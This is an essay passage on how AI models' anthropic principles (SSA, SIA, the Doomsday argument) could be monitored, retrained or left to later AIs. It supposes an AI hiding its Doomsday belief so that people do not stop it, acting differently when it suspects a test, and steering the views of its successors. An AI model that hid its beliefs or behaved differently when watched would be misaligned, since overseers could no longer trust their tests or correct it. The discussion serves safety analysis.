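A developer could also monitor which principle a model adopts and intervene if it looks dangerous. Asking the model about Sleeping Beauty is easy, but its answer may change. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that Claude sometimes became a double halfer, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of posts defending that view and being talked through the argument. Two instances of the same model could therefore hold different principles at the same time, and a test before release would not detect changes that happen in later conversations.

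An AI that took the Doomsday argument seriously might also hide its belief, expecting people to stop it from acting. Tests that offer choices are harder to evade than direct questions, particularly if the AI can't tell them from real work. The coupon and the question about the colony would together show a lot about a model's values and how it makes choices, but only when the stakes are low. An AI that suspects a test can pay 67p for a coupon regardless of what it would do if it believed the world was about to end.

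Developers also need a plan for acting on the results of monitoring. Training a model to answer 1/2 instead of 1/3 might change only its answer, not the principle behind it. If the training did change the principle in a model that had paired SIA with CDT, it would break a pairing that worked. The model would start refusing the coupon at any price above 50p, and so miss purchases between 50p and 67p that gain money on average.

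### Leaving the question to wiser successors

The remaining option is for developers to postpone the problem. Few decisions depend on anthropics today, and later AIs may understand it far better than people do. Cooper and colleagues built an index of what they call conceptual reasoning, meaning argument about questions that no experiment or proof can settle, and found that AI scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, and they estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91.

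The main objection is that the first AIs will influence what their successors conclude. Some ideas, sometimes called "wisdom concepts", help define what would count as a catastrophic mistake, but no test can show which version of them is correct. Examples include anthropic principles and standards for choosing a prior or for telling philosophical progress from manipulation. An AI that accepts SSA will regard a successor that ignores the Doomsday argument as reckless, and will try to build one that takes it seriously. Even a much more intelligent successor may agree, because it inherited the standard by which it judges the question.

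Asking the AI to reflect for longer doesn't solve this problem, because it needs some idea of what good reflection is before it starts. If it asks copies of itself to answer that question, they start from the same idea. It could look up what its developers thought and work out what they would have believed if they had been wiser, but then it needs a definition of "wiser". An AI could be excellent at engineering, want to help people, and still answer all these questions in ways its developers would reject.

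The measurements of conceptual reasoning have a similar problem. The largest part of the index compares a model's ratings of arguments with human ratings, and one researcher rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Other experts who rated some of them largely agreed with her, at least compared with how much models differed from the human raters. But a model trained to match those ratings would learn her standards along with her skill. Another part of the index checks whether a model's answers are logically consistent. This is a good way to find confused reasoning, but it can't show whether SSA or SIA is right, because a believer in either can be consistent.

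A defender of postponement can answer that people need to settle only a few starting attitudes for the first AIs. They could train these AIs to treat anthropic principles as an open question, record which of their conclusions depend on such a principle, and preserve a range of views among their successors. This seems much easier than solving the Sleeping Beauty problem. It would also give later people and AIs a chance to notice if an early system had steered the debate.

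Postponement still depends on the first AIs waiting, and some situations give them reasons not to. An AI that expects rivals to commit to bargaining positions has a reason to commit first, and an AI convinced that extinction is near will think it has no time to consult a successor. The developer therefore has to give that AI a reason to wait that still holds after it has accepted the Doomsday argument.
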